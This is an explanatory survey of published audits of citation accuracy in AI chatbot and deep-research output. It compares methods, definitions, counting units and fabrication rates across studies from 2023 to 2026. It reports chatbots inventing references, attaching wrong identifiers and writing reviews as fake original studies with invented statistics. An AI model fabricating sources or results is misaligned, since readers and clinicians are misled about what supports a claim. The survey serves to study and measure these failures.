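# Audits of citation accuracy in AI-written literature reviews and deep-research reports

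## What a citation audit checks and how it is carried out

A citation audit checks the references in a set of texts, or the claims attached to those references, and reports how often they are wrong. Since 2023, researchers have applied this method to text written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write literature reviews, medical answers and long research reports with references, and readers cannot quickly tell a sound reference from a bad one. Published error rates range from under 1% to well over half. Some of this variation comes from differences between the systems, and much of it comes from what the auditors chose to count.

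### The systems under audit

The simplest system is a chatbot with no search engine, so its references come from what the model retained from training. A research assistant retrieves papers or web pages and then writes a short answer citing them, as does an ordinary chatbot with web search switched on. A deep-research tool is an agent, meaning a model that runs its own searches over many steps, and then writes a long report with citations. In one experiment in *Cited but Not Verified*, PricewaterhouseCoopers' audit of such agents, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 150 tool calls.

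The same product can belong to any of these groups, depending on its settings and the year, so an error rate "for ChatGPT" means little unless the reader knows whether the model could search.

### Why a model invents references

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. References follow a regular pattern of surnames, a year, a title in the field's vocabulary, a journal, and volume and page numbers. A model trained on many references can produce one that fits this pattern for almost any topic, but when it writes from memory, it has no catalogue in which to check that the work exists.

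In the first large hand-checked audit, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) doubt that ChatGPT produces references by prediction alone. If it did, they argue, we might expect every reference to be wrong, but many were right. They tentatively suggest that ChatGPT tries to recognise references and copy them exactly, and fabricates them when it fails to recognise them.

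That argument seems hasty. A model can predict a famous reference word for word without any special treatment if the reference appeared thousands of times in its training data. Walters and Wilder's own data fit this simpler explanation fairly well, since only 2% of the fabricated journal articles were attributed to a journal that does not exist. Journal names appear in print constantly, while the title of a minor paper may appear only a few times. Still, nobody in this exchange tested the mechanism directly.

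With retrieval, the system can copy a reference's title and link from a record in its input. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared models with and without web access on medical questions in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Nature Communications published the peer-reviewed version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, in April 2025.) For models without web access, only 40–70% of the web addresses worked. The Internet Archive held old copies of at most 6.5% of the dead addresses tested for any model, so most had probably never existed. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but about 30% of its statements were not supported by any source it cited.

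A model with search tools can still write identifiers from memory instead of copying them from the record, though. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three models ten biomedical search tools and a set of unsolved research questions. Only about 35 of the 4,863 identifiers they cited (0.7%) were invented. But for one model, GLM-5.1, 84.7% of identifiers led to a real record, and the ones it invented were mostly clinical-trial numbers that it had supplied "based on training knowledge".

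Even with retrieval, the model still writes each sentence by prediction. It can blend one page with another, or with what it retained from training, and then attach a valid link to the result. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a finding by van Dort and Heuss that, inside one retrieval-based model, the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

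### Five questions about one sentence

Suppose a model's review contains the sentence "Weekly balance classes cut falls among people over 70 by 40%", and cites Harlow and Okoye, "Balance training and falls in later life", *Ageing and Mobility*, volume 12, 2018. Both the sentence and the reference are invented for this example. An auditor can ask five questions about them.

The auditor checks whether the cited work exists by searching for its title and authors. If no such paper turns up, the reference is fabricated. If the title belongs to a real article by other people, it is a chimeric reference, a fabrication that combines details of a real work with invented ones. Some cases are unclear, so auditors need a rule for deciding them. Walters and Wilder counted a work as real if they found a match or near-match on both title and authors. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a conference paper cited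 with the right authors and venue but a much shorter title. Google Scholar and the computer-science index DBLP returned nothing, and only a long manual search turned up the real paper.

An audit checks whether a citation's details are correct. A wrong year or volume number is a bibliographic error, and a patient reader can still find the paper. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checks each field and separates values with no source at all from values that belong to another real paper or another version of the same one. This distinction helps with diagnosis, since a value taken from another paper or version suggests that the system fetched the wrong record.

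Auditors disagree about whether to call a wrong detail in a citation a "hallucination". *CiteAudit* (2026) does so for a wrong year or venue, while Walters and Wilder would count the same mistake as an error in a real reference. The choice can change the reported rate tenfold. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots with web search. It matched 7,676 citations to a study and found wrong details in 232 of them. Another 23 citations matched no real publication. Counting only those 23 as hallucinations gives a rate of about 0.3%, and adding the citations with wrong details raises it to about 3.3%.

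Auditors check whether the cited paper is on the topic, because a real paper with correct details can still be about something else. Jeong gives an example from the audit's own records. A model generated the claim that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a working PubMed identifier. The identifier led to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine, although the efficacy figure was roughly correct and the model's text named the right trial.

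The audit checks whether the cited source supports the claim. Harlow and Okoye might have studied balance classes and falls and found no difference, or they might have measured confidence in walking and never counted falls. In both cases the sentence is counted as an unsupported claim, a category that includes claims the source contradicts and claims it doesn't address.

*Is the finding reported as the source reports it?* Suppose the paper did find fewer falls after weekly classes, but the 40% figure came from a subgroup of women over 80. The figure for all participants was 15%, with a margin of error that included no effect. A lenient checker would pass the sentence, but it contains a misattributed finding, because the review credits the source with a different result from the one it reported. Many audits combine this question with the previous one, and how strictly they check it matters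 a great deal. A checker who reads only titles and abstracts, as Jeong's software judges did in the main analysis, will catch the ophthalmology paper but may well miss the subgroup.

Passing one of these checks does not reliably predict passing the next. Onweller and colleagues scored working links, topical relevance and factual support separately. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar scores for relevance (93.7% and 95.7%) but not for factual support (47.7% and 76.8%). A language model did the scoring and counted uncertain cases as failures, along with claims that the source contradicted or did not address, so the absolute scores should be treated with some caution. The 29-point gap between two systems with similar relevance scores is harder to attribute to the scoring method.

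A citation can also fail one check and pass a later one. The reviewers in *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological disease, needed a category for links that led to a page other than the cited source but one that still contained the information.

### From topics to a rate

An auditor first chooses which systems and topics to test. Liu, Jin and colleagues took 20 questions from Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence, choosing reviews that came out after the chatbots' training data ended. Wu and colleagues downloaded 1,200 web pages from two medical reference sites and a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4 write a question from each. The full list an auditor draws from is called the sampling frame, and the resulting rate strictly describes only that list.

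The auditor next generates the texts, normally entering each prompt in a fresh session so that earlier conversation cannot affect the output. The auditor has to save the output because the same prompt may produce different references each time. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* acknowledges this limitation in its own test of chatbots without retrieval.

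Extracting references is easy because a bibliography is already a list, but extracting claims is hard because the auditor has to split prose into statements. For example, Wu and colleagues took a sentence giving the rate of a complication as 28.4% in men and 1.2% in women and split it in two, since a source might support one figure and not the other. The auditor then has to match each statement to its sources. Audits differ in how they do this, for example when three sentences have a single citation at the end of the last.

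- Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, count only citations inside the sentence, which gives one claim-source pair and two sentences without a source.
- Onweller and colleagues apply the citation backwards to the uncited sentences before it, which gives three pairs.
- Wu and colleagues test every statement against every source in the whole response, because they found the intended pairing too difficult to determine.

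Audits may classify the same two problems differently, as missing citations or as unsupported claims. Extraction can also go wrong. Because of a fault in Jeong's software, about 11% of the extracted "claims" were scraps of reference text. With no claim to assess, the judge marked them as unsupported until Jeong fixed the fault and reran the check.

If there are too many items to check, the auditor draws a sample. The sample size needed depends partly on whether errors cluster within documents.

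An audit usually starts with the checks that take the least work. For student dissertations, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) proposes looking up every reference, then comparing the details of those that exist, and finally reading the cited passages for a selected few. A person or an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim, can do the reading. Wu and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs. That agreement is respectable, but the choice of judge can still change the result. When Jeong ran the support check with two judges, one found that 15.9% of real citations failed to support their claim and the other found 10.6%.

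### What to divide by

In the last step, the auditor chooses a unit and counts. Audits use four units: the reference, the claim-source pair (one statement and one source cited for it), the statement, and the whole document.

For example, a short review might have four references, A to D, and six statements that need a source. Statement 1 cites A, which supports it, and B, which does not. Statement 2 cites A and statement 3 cites C, and each source supports the statement that cites it. Statement 4 cites D, which does not exist. Statements 5 and 6 cite nothing.

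| Unit | What counts as an error | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The work does not exist | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Claim-source pair | The source does not support the claim | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Statement | No cited source supports it | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Whole document | At least one statement lacks support | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All four rates are correct. The document rate is the harshest, and it rises with length. If each statement independently had a 5% chance of lacking support, a text of 20 statements would have a 64% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. Wu and colleagues found the same effect for GPT-4 with search, where about 30% of statements lacked support but nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

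Two measures do most of the work in support checks:

citation accuracy = claim-source pairs in which the source supports the claim ÷ all claim-source pairs checked

citation coverage = statements with at least one cited source that supports them ÷ all statements that need a source

In the example, accuracy is 3/5, or 60%, and coverage is 3/6, or 50%. An auditor who excludes the pair with source D, because D doesn't exist and can't be read, gets an accuracy of 3/4, or 75%. Jeong's support figures also exclude invented identifiers.

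Liu, Zhang and Liang use similar measures, which they call citation precision and citation recall, and show that the two can differ widely. In one of their worked examples, three statements carry eight citations between them. Each statement has one citation that supports it, so recall is 100%, but the other five citations add no support, so precision is only 37.5%. A system can therefore raise its recall by citing indiscriminately. The four search engines they audited in early 2023 showed the opposite pattern, with an average precision of 74.5% and an average recall of only 51.5%.

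An audit also needs a rule for partial support. Liu, Zhang and Liang give credit when two sources each support only part of a sentence but together support all of it. Jeong's main judge rated 37.4% of real citations as supporting, 46.7% as partly supporting and 15.9% as not supporting. Accuracy is therefore 37% if partial support counts as inaccurate and 84% if it counts as accurate.

Audits do not use standard names for these checks. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* uses "citation accuracy" to mean the match between a reference's details and its PubMed record. It found 49.34% of citations fully correct in that sense, and describes the figure as an upper bound on reliability because the study did not check whether the cited studies supported the claims.

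## Checking by hand whether chatbot references exist

In the first audits of chatbot references, researchers searched for each cited work and recorded whether they found it. Others were still doing this in 2026, mostly in medicine. The method needs no special software, but auditors have to decide when to stop searching and how many details can be wrong before a reference no longer counts as a reference to a real paper. They have made these decisions differently, which accounts for some of the differences between the rates they report.

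### Searching for one reference

To check the invented reference from earlier, Harlow and Okoye's "Balance training and falls in later life", *Ageing and Mobility*, volume 12, 2018, a checker would usually search for the exact title first, since few papers share one. If that returns nothing, they try the authors' names with a few distinctive words from the title, in case the model paraphrased it. They then repeat both searches in other databases, because each covers only part of the literature. If those fail too, they open volume 12 of the journal and read the table of contents.

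In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked whether chatbot references existed by searching Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, PubMed, Scopus, the library catalogue WorldCat, the Directory of Open Access Journals and publishers' own sites. Before calling a work fabricated, they browsed the journal issue and ran a search on the publisher's website. These checks matter because a search can miss a real paper. A paper's absence from the issue's table of contents is much better evidence of fabrication than an empty results page, but it isn't proof, since the model may have given the wrong volume for a real paper.

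A shorter search can only raise the measured fabrication rate, because any real references it misses are counted as fabricated. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) audited chatbot answers about a skin disease. They searched PubMed and Google Scholar for the references, but their prompt had asked for any "journal/source" and a web link. A patient charity's web page would probably appear in neither database, so a few of the references they classed as hallucinated may be real. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, the CrossRef registry and Google Scholar, and then CNKI, a Chinese database that few English-speaking checkers would think to use.

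Looking up a reference by its DOI or PubMed number (PMID) would be quicker, but chatbots often get these identifiers wrong, even for real papers. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, found a wrong PMID in 93% of references. One of these references had the right authors, title and journal, but the wrong year, volume, pages and PMID. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, found a correct DOI for only 13 of 82 real papers from GPT-3.5 and 17 of 84 from GPT-4. An auditor who relied on the DOI would have wrongly rejected over 80% of these real papers.

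A checker can also mistake an invented reference for a real one because its identifier works. *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* lists an invented trial of the drug clomipramine for migraine whose PMID led to a real article unrelated to headaches. A working identifier therefore doesn't show that a reference exists unless the title it leads to matches the one cited.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a 2026 audit in neurocritical care (intensive care for brain injury and stroke), reports that 3 of its 85 fabricated references carried a correct identifier. This is hard to reconcile with its coding rule, which accepted an identifier as correct only if it led to a publication matching the cited title and authors. A reference with a matching publication isn't fabricated, so the auditors either applied the rule too generously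 to some identifiers or misclassified three real papers as fabricated.

### When a flawed reference still counts as real

Suppose a model gets Harlow and Okoye's paper slightly wrong, giving the title as "Balance training and falls in old age" and the year as 2016. Walters and Wilder would count it as real under their near-match rule and record the errors separately. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would likewise call it "authentic but inaccurate". Chelli and colleagues would probably call it hallucinated, because they used that label whenever any two of the title, first author and year were wrong.

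The year is an unreliable criterion for such a rule because papers often have both an online date and a print date. Walters and Wilder found that ChatGPT tended to confuse the two for older works, and that the year was wrong in 22% of GPT-3.5's real references and 16% of GPT-4's. Under the two-out-of-three rule, one more error would make any of these references count as a hallucination.

The neurocritical care audit shows how far the definition can move a rate, because its raters scored every reference from 0 to 3. They adapted the scale from *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, a 2024 comparison of five tools. A score of 0 means fully accurate, and 1 means a minor slip such as a typo. A score of 2 means a major error such as a wrong author or year, and 3 means that no such work exists. The same 300 references then give three rates:

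| What counts as an error | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-4 | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any inaccuracy (score 1 or more) | 69% | 23% | 73% | 55.0% |
| A major error or worse (score 2 or more) | 44% | 10% | 66% | 40% |
| The work does not exist (score 3) | 27% | 8% | 50% | 28.3% |

The audit uses "hallucination" for the top row, where GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 are nearly level. On the bottom row, Grok-4 looks almost twice as bad. But each model wrote ten references per answer, and references in the same answer tend to go wrong together. Once the analysis allowed for this, the bottom-row difference between 50% and 27% was no longer statistically significant.

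The 2023 results change just as much when real references with errors are counted along with fabricated ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that 47% of the references they checked were fabricated and only 7% were entirely correct, so the rate rises from 47% to 93%. In Walters and Wilder's data, it rises from 55% to 74% for GPT-3.5 and from 18% to roughly 38% for GPT-4.

Auditors also have to decide whether to count a reference once or every time a chatbot gives it. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, had several librarians put the same requests to six chatbots and counted the results both ways. For Microsoft's Copilot, 42% of references were hallucinated when every appearance counted, and 73% when each distinct reference counted once. The rate rose because Copilot kept returning the same real papers to different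 librarians, while its hallucinated references were mostly new each time. Removing repeats cut the real references from 118 to 27 but the hallucinated ones only from 84 to 72. For ChatGPT, removing repeats raised the rate from about 70% to 81%.

Both counts are correct. The first is closer to what a user can expect from any single reference they see, and the second describes the distinct references that a group of users would collect.

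### Whether two checkers agree

When a cited paper doesn't turn up at once, whether a checker concludes that it exists depends on how long they are willing to look. A checker who already thinks that Grok invents references may give up on Grok's a little sooner. The two specialists in the neurocritical care audit therefore scored references in random order, without knowing which model had produced them.

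They agreed on 286 of the 300 references, or 95.3%. Since two people would sometimes agree by luck, auditors usually also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The audit reports a kappa of 0.91, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This figure probably describes agreement on whether a reference contained any error, not on whether the work exists. In the final scores, 55% of references had some inaccuracy and 45% had none. Two people guessing in those proportions would agree 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. The observed agreement was 95.3%, so kappa would be (0.953 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) = 0.91. Using all four scores gives 0.93. The distinction matters little, since the specialists rarely disagreed on anything.

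Kang and colleagues' two reviewers agreed less often, on 80.9% of 157 records (kappa 0.70), and settled the other 30 by rechecking the databases. The final table has 176 citations, so the kappa doesn't seem to cover all of them. The lower agreement isn't surprising, because the reviewers had five categories to choose from, including "partially verifiable" and a separate one for vague mentions of guidelines.

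Other audits give less evidence of how reliable their checks were. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had two researchers search independently and discuss their disagreements, but don't report how often they disagreed. Walters and Wilder don't report a disagreement rate either. Uçar and colleagues relied on one checker, and readers can't judge from the results how accurate that person was.

### The audits of 2023

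Walters and Wilder's audit is still a good model for a hand check, mainly because they looked for every work cited. They chose 42 topics like those American students write about in first-year composition courses, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. In the first week of April 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each to write a paper of about 2,000 words on every topic, with at least five scholarly sources. All 84 papers were shorter than 1,400 words, and 12 of those by GPT-3.5 cited fewer than five works. Together, the papers cited 636 works.

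The overall rates, 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4, hide large differences between types of publication:

| Type of work | GPT-3.5: fabricated (number cited) | GPT-4: fabricated (number cited) |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 73% (128) | 18% (255) |
| Books | 23% (78) | 8% (126) |
| Book chapters | 70% (10) | 70% (23) |
| Websites | 50% (6) | 10% (10) |

GPT-3.5's overall rate would have been much worse if it had cited fewer books. GPT-4 did much better on articles but apparently no better on chapters, though 10 and 23 chapters are too few for a firm conclusion. The fabricated references also looked convincing. GPT-3.5 attached a web link to 18% of its fabricated references and only 5% of its real ones, so a link was, if anything, a sign of fabrication. Only one of the 84 papers, written by GPT-3.5, included a note that its bibliography was a sample and did not represent actual sources.

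Walters and Wilder also collected six earlier audits of ChatGPT, with fabrication rates between 17% and 94%. Across all six, 51% of 732 references were fabricated. That average deserves little weight because one radiology study supplied 343 of the references. The 94% rate came from a geography study with 18 references.

One of the six was by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 on 12 April 2023, within days of Walters and Wilder. They asked it for 30 short medical papers for a general audience, each with at least three references indexed in Medline, the main database behind PubMed. They also asked for a PMID for every reference. Of the 115 references, 54 were fabricated, 53 were real but inaccurate, and 8 were correct.

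Only 8 references were fully correct, partly because of the prompt. The checkers assessed seven details of each reference, and the PMID was the one most often wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that accuracy might have been better if they hadn't asked for it. Accuracy would still have been low, because the volume number was wrong in 64% of references, so at most 36% could have been fully correct without the PMID.

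Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for journal papers, so their 47% is better compared with Walters and Wilder's 73% for journal articles from the same model than with the overall 55%. Differences in topics and prompts probably account for much of the gap between 47% and 73%.

Chelli and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard the harder task of listing randomised trials that met a systematic review's inclusion criteria. Each chatbot received the criteria from 11 reviews of treatments for rotator cuff problems in the shoulder, all published in 2020. By the two-out-of-three rule, 55 of GPT-3.5's 139 references were hallucinated (39.6%), along with 34 of GPT-4's 119 (28.6%) and 95 of Bard's 104 (91.3%). The paper's total of 471 analysed references includes 109 from the original human reviews and 362 from the chatbots.

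Some of the references counted as hallucinated may have been real papers with two wrong details. Chelli and colleagues don't report how many, and they describe GPT-3.5's hallucinated references as "nonexisting" in their discussion section. Among the GPT papers that passed the test, the title was right in 99% of cases and the author list in 87%. These rates are high partly because the rule had already removed every paper with two errors in the title, first author and year. The exact rule hardly matters for Bard. In one answer, four of its five titles began with the same nine words about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, and all four supposedly appeared in the journal *Arthroscopy*.

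Chelli and colleagues also tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers, and kept whichever answer was longer. This could have raised the rates of invented references if chatbots fill long lists by making up the last few entries.

### Audits published in 2026

On 10 March 2026, the neurocritical care audit tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on ten topics. Its prompts required each model to answer from its training data only, list exactly ten peer-reviewed papers from 2020 or later, and avoid fabrication. A model that could recall only six suitable papers could not follow all three instructions, because it would have to either list fewer than ten or invent the rest.

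The auditors used the ordinary paid web interfaces because, they said, most clinicians do. But they turned off web search, which those clinicians could have used. The 28.3% fabrication rate is therefore a fair measure of what the models can recall without search, but a poor guide to what a doctor would get from ordinary use of the same websites.

Uçar and colleagues also left web search off. In December 2025, they asked three free chatbots 20 questions from Quora about rosacea, a chronic skin disease of the face. Each chatbot first answered without any mention of sources. In a second prompt, the researchers asked for full citations to the "specific external references used" in the answer.

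With search off, the chatbots hadn't consulted any external references, so the honest reply would have been to say so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to give specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, while ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them for all 20. The audit collected 298 references: 43 from Claude, 152 from ChatGPT and 103 from DeepSeek.

Uçar and colleagues define the hallucination rate as a share of all the references a model gave, but report it separately for each question. The rates ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek, while Claude had hallucinated references in one answer, at a rate of 12.5%. Readers can't calculate an overall rate from these ranges, because 50% could mean one reference out of two or six out of twelve.

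Kang and colleagues published their audit in July 2026, but the answers date from 6 April 2025. They put ten parents' questions about surgery for hypospadias, a genital malformation in boys, to five free chatbots and asked for sources. Their results depend heavily on a category that the other audits lack:

| Model | Citations | Verifiable | Partially verifiable | Fabricated | Names only a guideline | No reference |
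|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 21 | 0 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

OpenEvidence, a specialised medical chatbot, gave 47 references, all of them real. Gemini also fabricated none, but mostly because it named guidelines without identifying the document or edition, which left little that could be false.

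Counting these mentions as citations also lowers the other chatbots' fabrication rates. Kang and colleagues report that DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 citations, or 33%. But only 19 of the 39 pointed to a particular work, and the 13 fabricated ones are 68% of those. Counting only references to particular works also raises ChatGPT-4o's rate from 15% to 42%. The rate for Zhipu Qingyan, a Chinese chatbot, rises from 24% to 80%, but that is based on only five references, four of them fabricated.

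### Why the old and new rates can't be compared

These audits don't establish whether OpenAI's models got better or worse over time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 47% of its references. GPT-4 fabricated 18% in April 2023, and GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% in March 2026. But GPT-4 chose its own books and articles for student essays, while GPT-5.3 had to produce ten recent papers on a specialist topic.

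Web search is a bigger problem still, because a chatbot with search can copy a reference that another has to recall. Several of these audits don't say whether it was on:

| Audit | When the chatbots answered | Web search | References from chatbots | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | April 2023 | Not stated, probably off | 636 | 18% and 55% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | April 2023 | Not stated, probably off | 115 | 47% |
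| Chelli and colleagues | Mid-2023 | Not stated | 362 | 29% to 91%, by the two-out-of-three rule |
| Ettien and colleagues | August and September 2024 | Not stated | Over 1,000, with repeats | 0% to about 70% |
| Kang and colleagues | April 2025 | Not stated in the main text | 176 | 0% to 33% |
| Uçar and colleagues | December 2025 | Off | 298 | No overall rate |
| *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* | March 2026 | Off | 300 | 8% to 50% |

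"Probably off" is a guess for the two earliest audits. Walters and Wilder describe ChatGPT as a text transformer and "not an information retrieval system", which suggests that it wasn't searching the web.

In Liu, Jin and colleagues' audit, which left search on, only about 0.3% of the chatbots' citations matched no real publication. Their prompts and topics differed too, so search may not explain the whole drop from 28%, but prompts alone seem unlikely to account for so large a difference.

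Search does not guarantee that a chatbot's references exist, however. In the comparison of five tools that introduced the hallucination score, Bing's chatbot did not score significantly better than ChatGPT 3.5, although Microsoft had built it around a search engine. SciSpace and Elicit, which are designed for finding papers, did best. Auditors therefore need to record which tool they used, where it searched, and whether the search setting was on. Ettien and colleagues report that they could not establish which versions all their librarians had used.

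### Whether the sources support the sentences

None of these audits systematically tested whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. In three of them (the neurocritical care audit, Chelli and colleagues, and Ettien and colleagues), the researchers asked for lists of papers, so there was no body of cited claims to test. The real papers on a list did not always fit the request. Chelli and colleagues had asked for randomised trials, but only 39% of GPT-3.5's real papers and 49% of GPT-4's were randomised studies.

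The other audits did have text to check. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to verify it, and Walters and Wilder made no systematic attempt to do so. Even a quick reading showed, though, that five of Walters and Wilder's 84 literature reviews were written up as original studies, with invented methods and results. One of those by GPT-4 included invented correlation coefficients and *p* values. A paper like that would pass an existence check if its references were real.

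Uçar and colleagues had one dermatologist score the answers for accuracy, separately from the reference check. Claude, which mostly declined to give references, scored lowest, at 3.90 out of 5, while ChatGPT scored 4.35 and DeepSeek 4.40. This expert gave higher accuracy scores to the chatbots that invented more references.

Kang and colleagues found the same mismatch when eight clinicians looked for unsafe advice. OpenEvidence, with its 47 real references, received five of the nine most serious warnings, and DeepSeek, with 13 fabricated ones, received none. These warnings concern only a handful of answers, so they are weak evidence of which chatbot is safer. In one of the answers, OpenEvidence recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for the milder form of the condition, which European guidelines reserve for other cases. It may have misread a real paper, or the paper itself may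 have recommended the treatment. Kang and colleagues can't tell which happened because they didn't compare the advice with the papers it cited.

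## How the choice of topics, prompts and models moves the rate

An auditor chooses the topics, prompts and models before sampling any references, and those choices determine which references the models produce. To measure an error rate for "AI literature reviews" in general, an auditor would need to draw topics at random from a list of the reviews people actually request. AI companies hold records of that kind, but none of the audits below used them.

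Auditors have mostly picked the topics themselves, often from their own fields, where they can spot a suspicious reference. Psychologists have asked about mental disorders, a civil engineer about structural engineering, and a library science department about how people look for information. A different list of topics could have given a very different rate.

### Six reviews of three disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested the effect of topic within one field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three disorders. Major depressive disorder has a huge literature, binge eating disorder has a moderate one, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) has the smallest. For each disorder they requested one general review and one specialised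 review of digital treatments, each about 2,000 words long with at least 20 peer-reviewed sources.

The researchers searched for every reference by hand, with nearly the same procedure and near-match rule as Walters and Wilder:

| Review | References | Fabricated | Fully correct, among the real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, general | 35 | 1 (3%) | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| Depression, digital treatments | 33 | 3 (9%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
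| Binge eating, general | 36 | 6 (17%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Binge eating, digital treatments | 24 | 11 (46%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder, general | 31 | 10 (32%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder, digital treatments | 17 | 4 (24%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All six | 176 | 35 (20%) | 77 of 141 (55%) |

(The abstract gives 20 correct references out of 34 for body dysmorphic disorder. The results section and the table have 10.)

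GPT-4o fabricated 6% of the references on depression, 28% on binge eating and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues report a *p* value of .001 for this difference, but their test treats the 176 references as independent. Each row of the table is one document from one run, so the comparison has only two documents per disorder. The two depression reviews had the lowest rates of the six, but this would happen one time in 15 if the rates were assigned at random.

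The evidence on specialised prompts is weaker. The specialised review had more fabricated references than the general one for depression and binge eating, but fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Overall, 17% of references in the general reviews and 24% in the specialised ones were fabricated. The difference isn't significant even if the references are treated as independent of each other, an assumption that makes a significant result more likely.

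Still, topic probably does make a difference, and other work points the same way.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on computer science and found that the model reproduced a work's bibliographic details more accurately the more citations the work had. Beyond roughly 1,000 citations, it reproduced the details almost word for word. An auditor who picks topics with many highly cited papers should therefore expect a low error rate.

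### Thirteen models and forty fields

*GhostCite* includes a much larger test of 13 models across 40 fields of computer science, with 331,809 usable references. The rates range from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

The *GhostCite* prompt named a field and an example paper, and required exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references. It also ruled out explanations, apologies and empty lists. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* used a similar output format, and notes that this format leaves the model no way to answer "I don't know". The rates therefore show what models do when they must fill a list. *GhostCite* describes them as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of real-world prevalence.

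To decide whether a reference existed, the researchers' software looked for its title in DBLP, Google Scholar and then the wider web. It accepted a title at least 90% similar to the one cited, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. It didn't check authors or years, so a chimeric reference with a real title and invented authors would pass. When the researchers checked 400 rejected references by hand, they confirmed 392 of the rejections, so false alarms can't explain much of the range.

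The average fabrication rate depends a good deal on which models are tested. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 22% of its citations, GPT-5 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%. Phi-4 and Hunyuan-A13B, which are much smaller models, had some of the worst rates. The 13 rates average 53%, or 35% without the five worst models.

The choice of field affects the rate about as much. The average rate was 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. With the same models and prompt, an auditor who chose the ten easiest fields would have reported about 34%, and one who chose the ten hardest about 67%. A model with a good overall rate can still do badly in a particular field, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in digital libraries, where its rate reached 97%.

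Some of these differences may come from the example papers. Grok 4 scored 100% in artificial intelligence, and a manual check showed that it had mostly assembled its titles from the example material in the prompt. In networking, the most frequent real reference was a paper on satellite routing that is not a classic in the field, so the models may well have been repeating the example. If so, a field's rate could depend heavily on which paper the researchers chose as its example.

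The software's rejection rate also rose with the date of the reference, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Any prompt that asks for recent work, as many audits' prompts do, will therefore raise the rate.

### Recent papers, famous papers and copied papers

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested the effect of publication date directly. He gave 101 topics from four fields to ten models, most of them small, without search. One prompt asked for the most important papers on a topic, and another asked for recent advances from 2020 to 2025. He ran each prompt three times. Under his strict matching rule, the models hallucinated 55.0% of references when asked for important papers and 74.1% when asked for recent ones, and every model did worse on recent papers.

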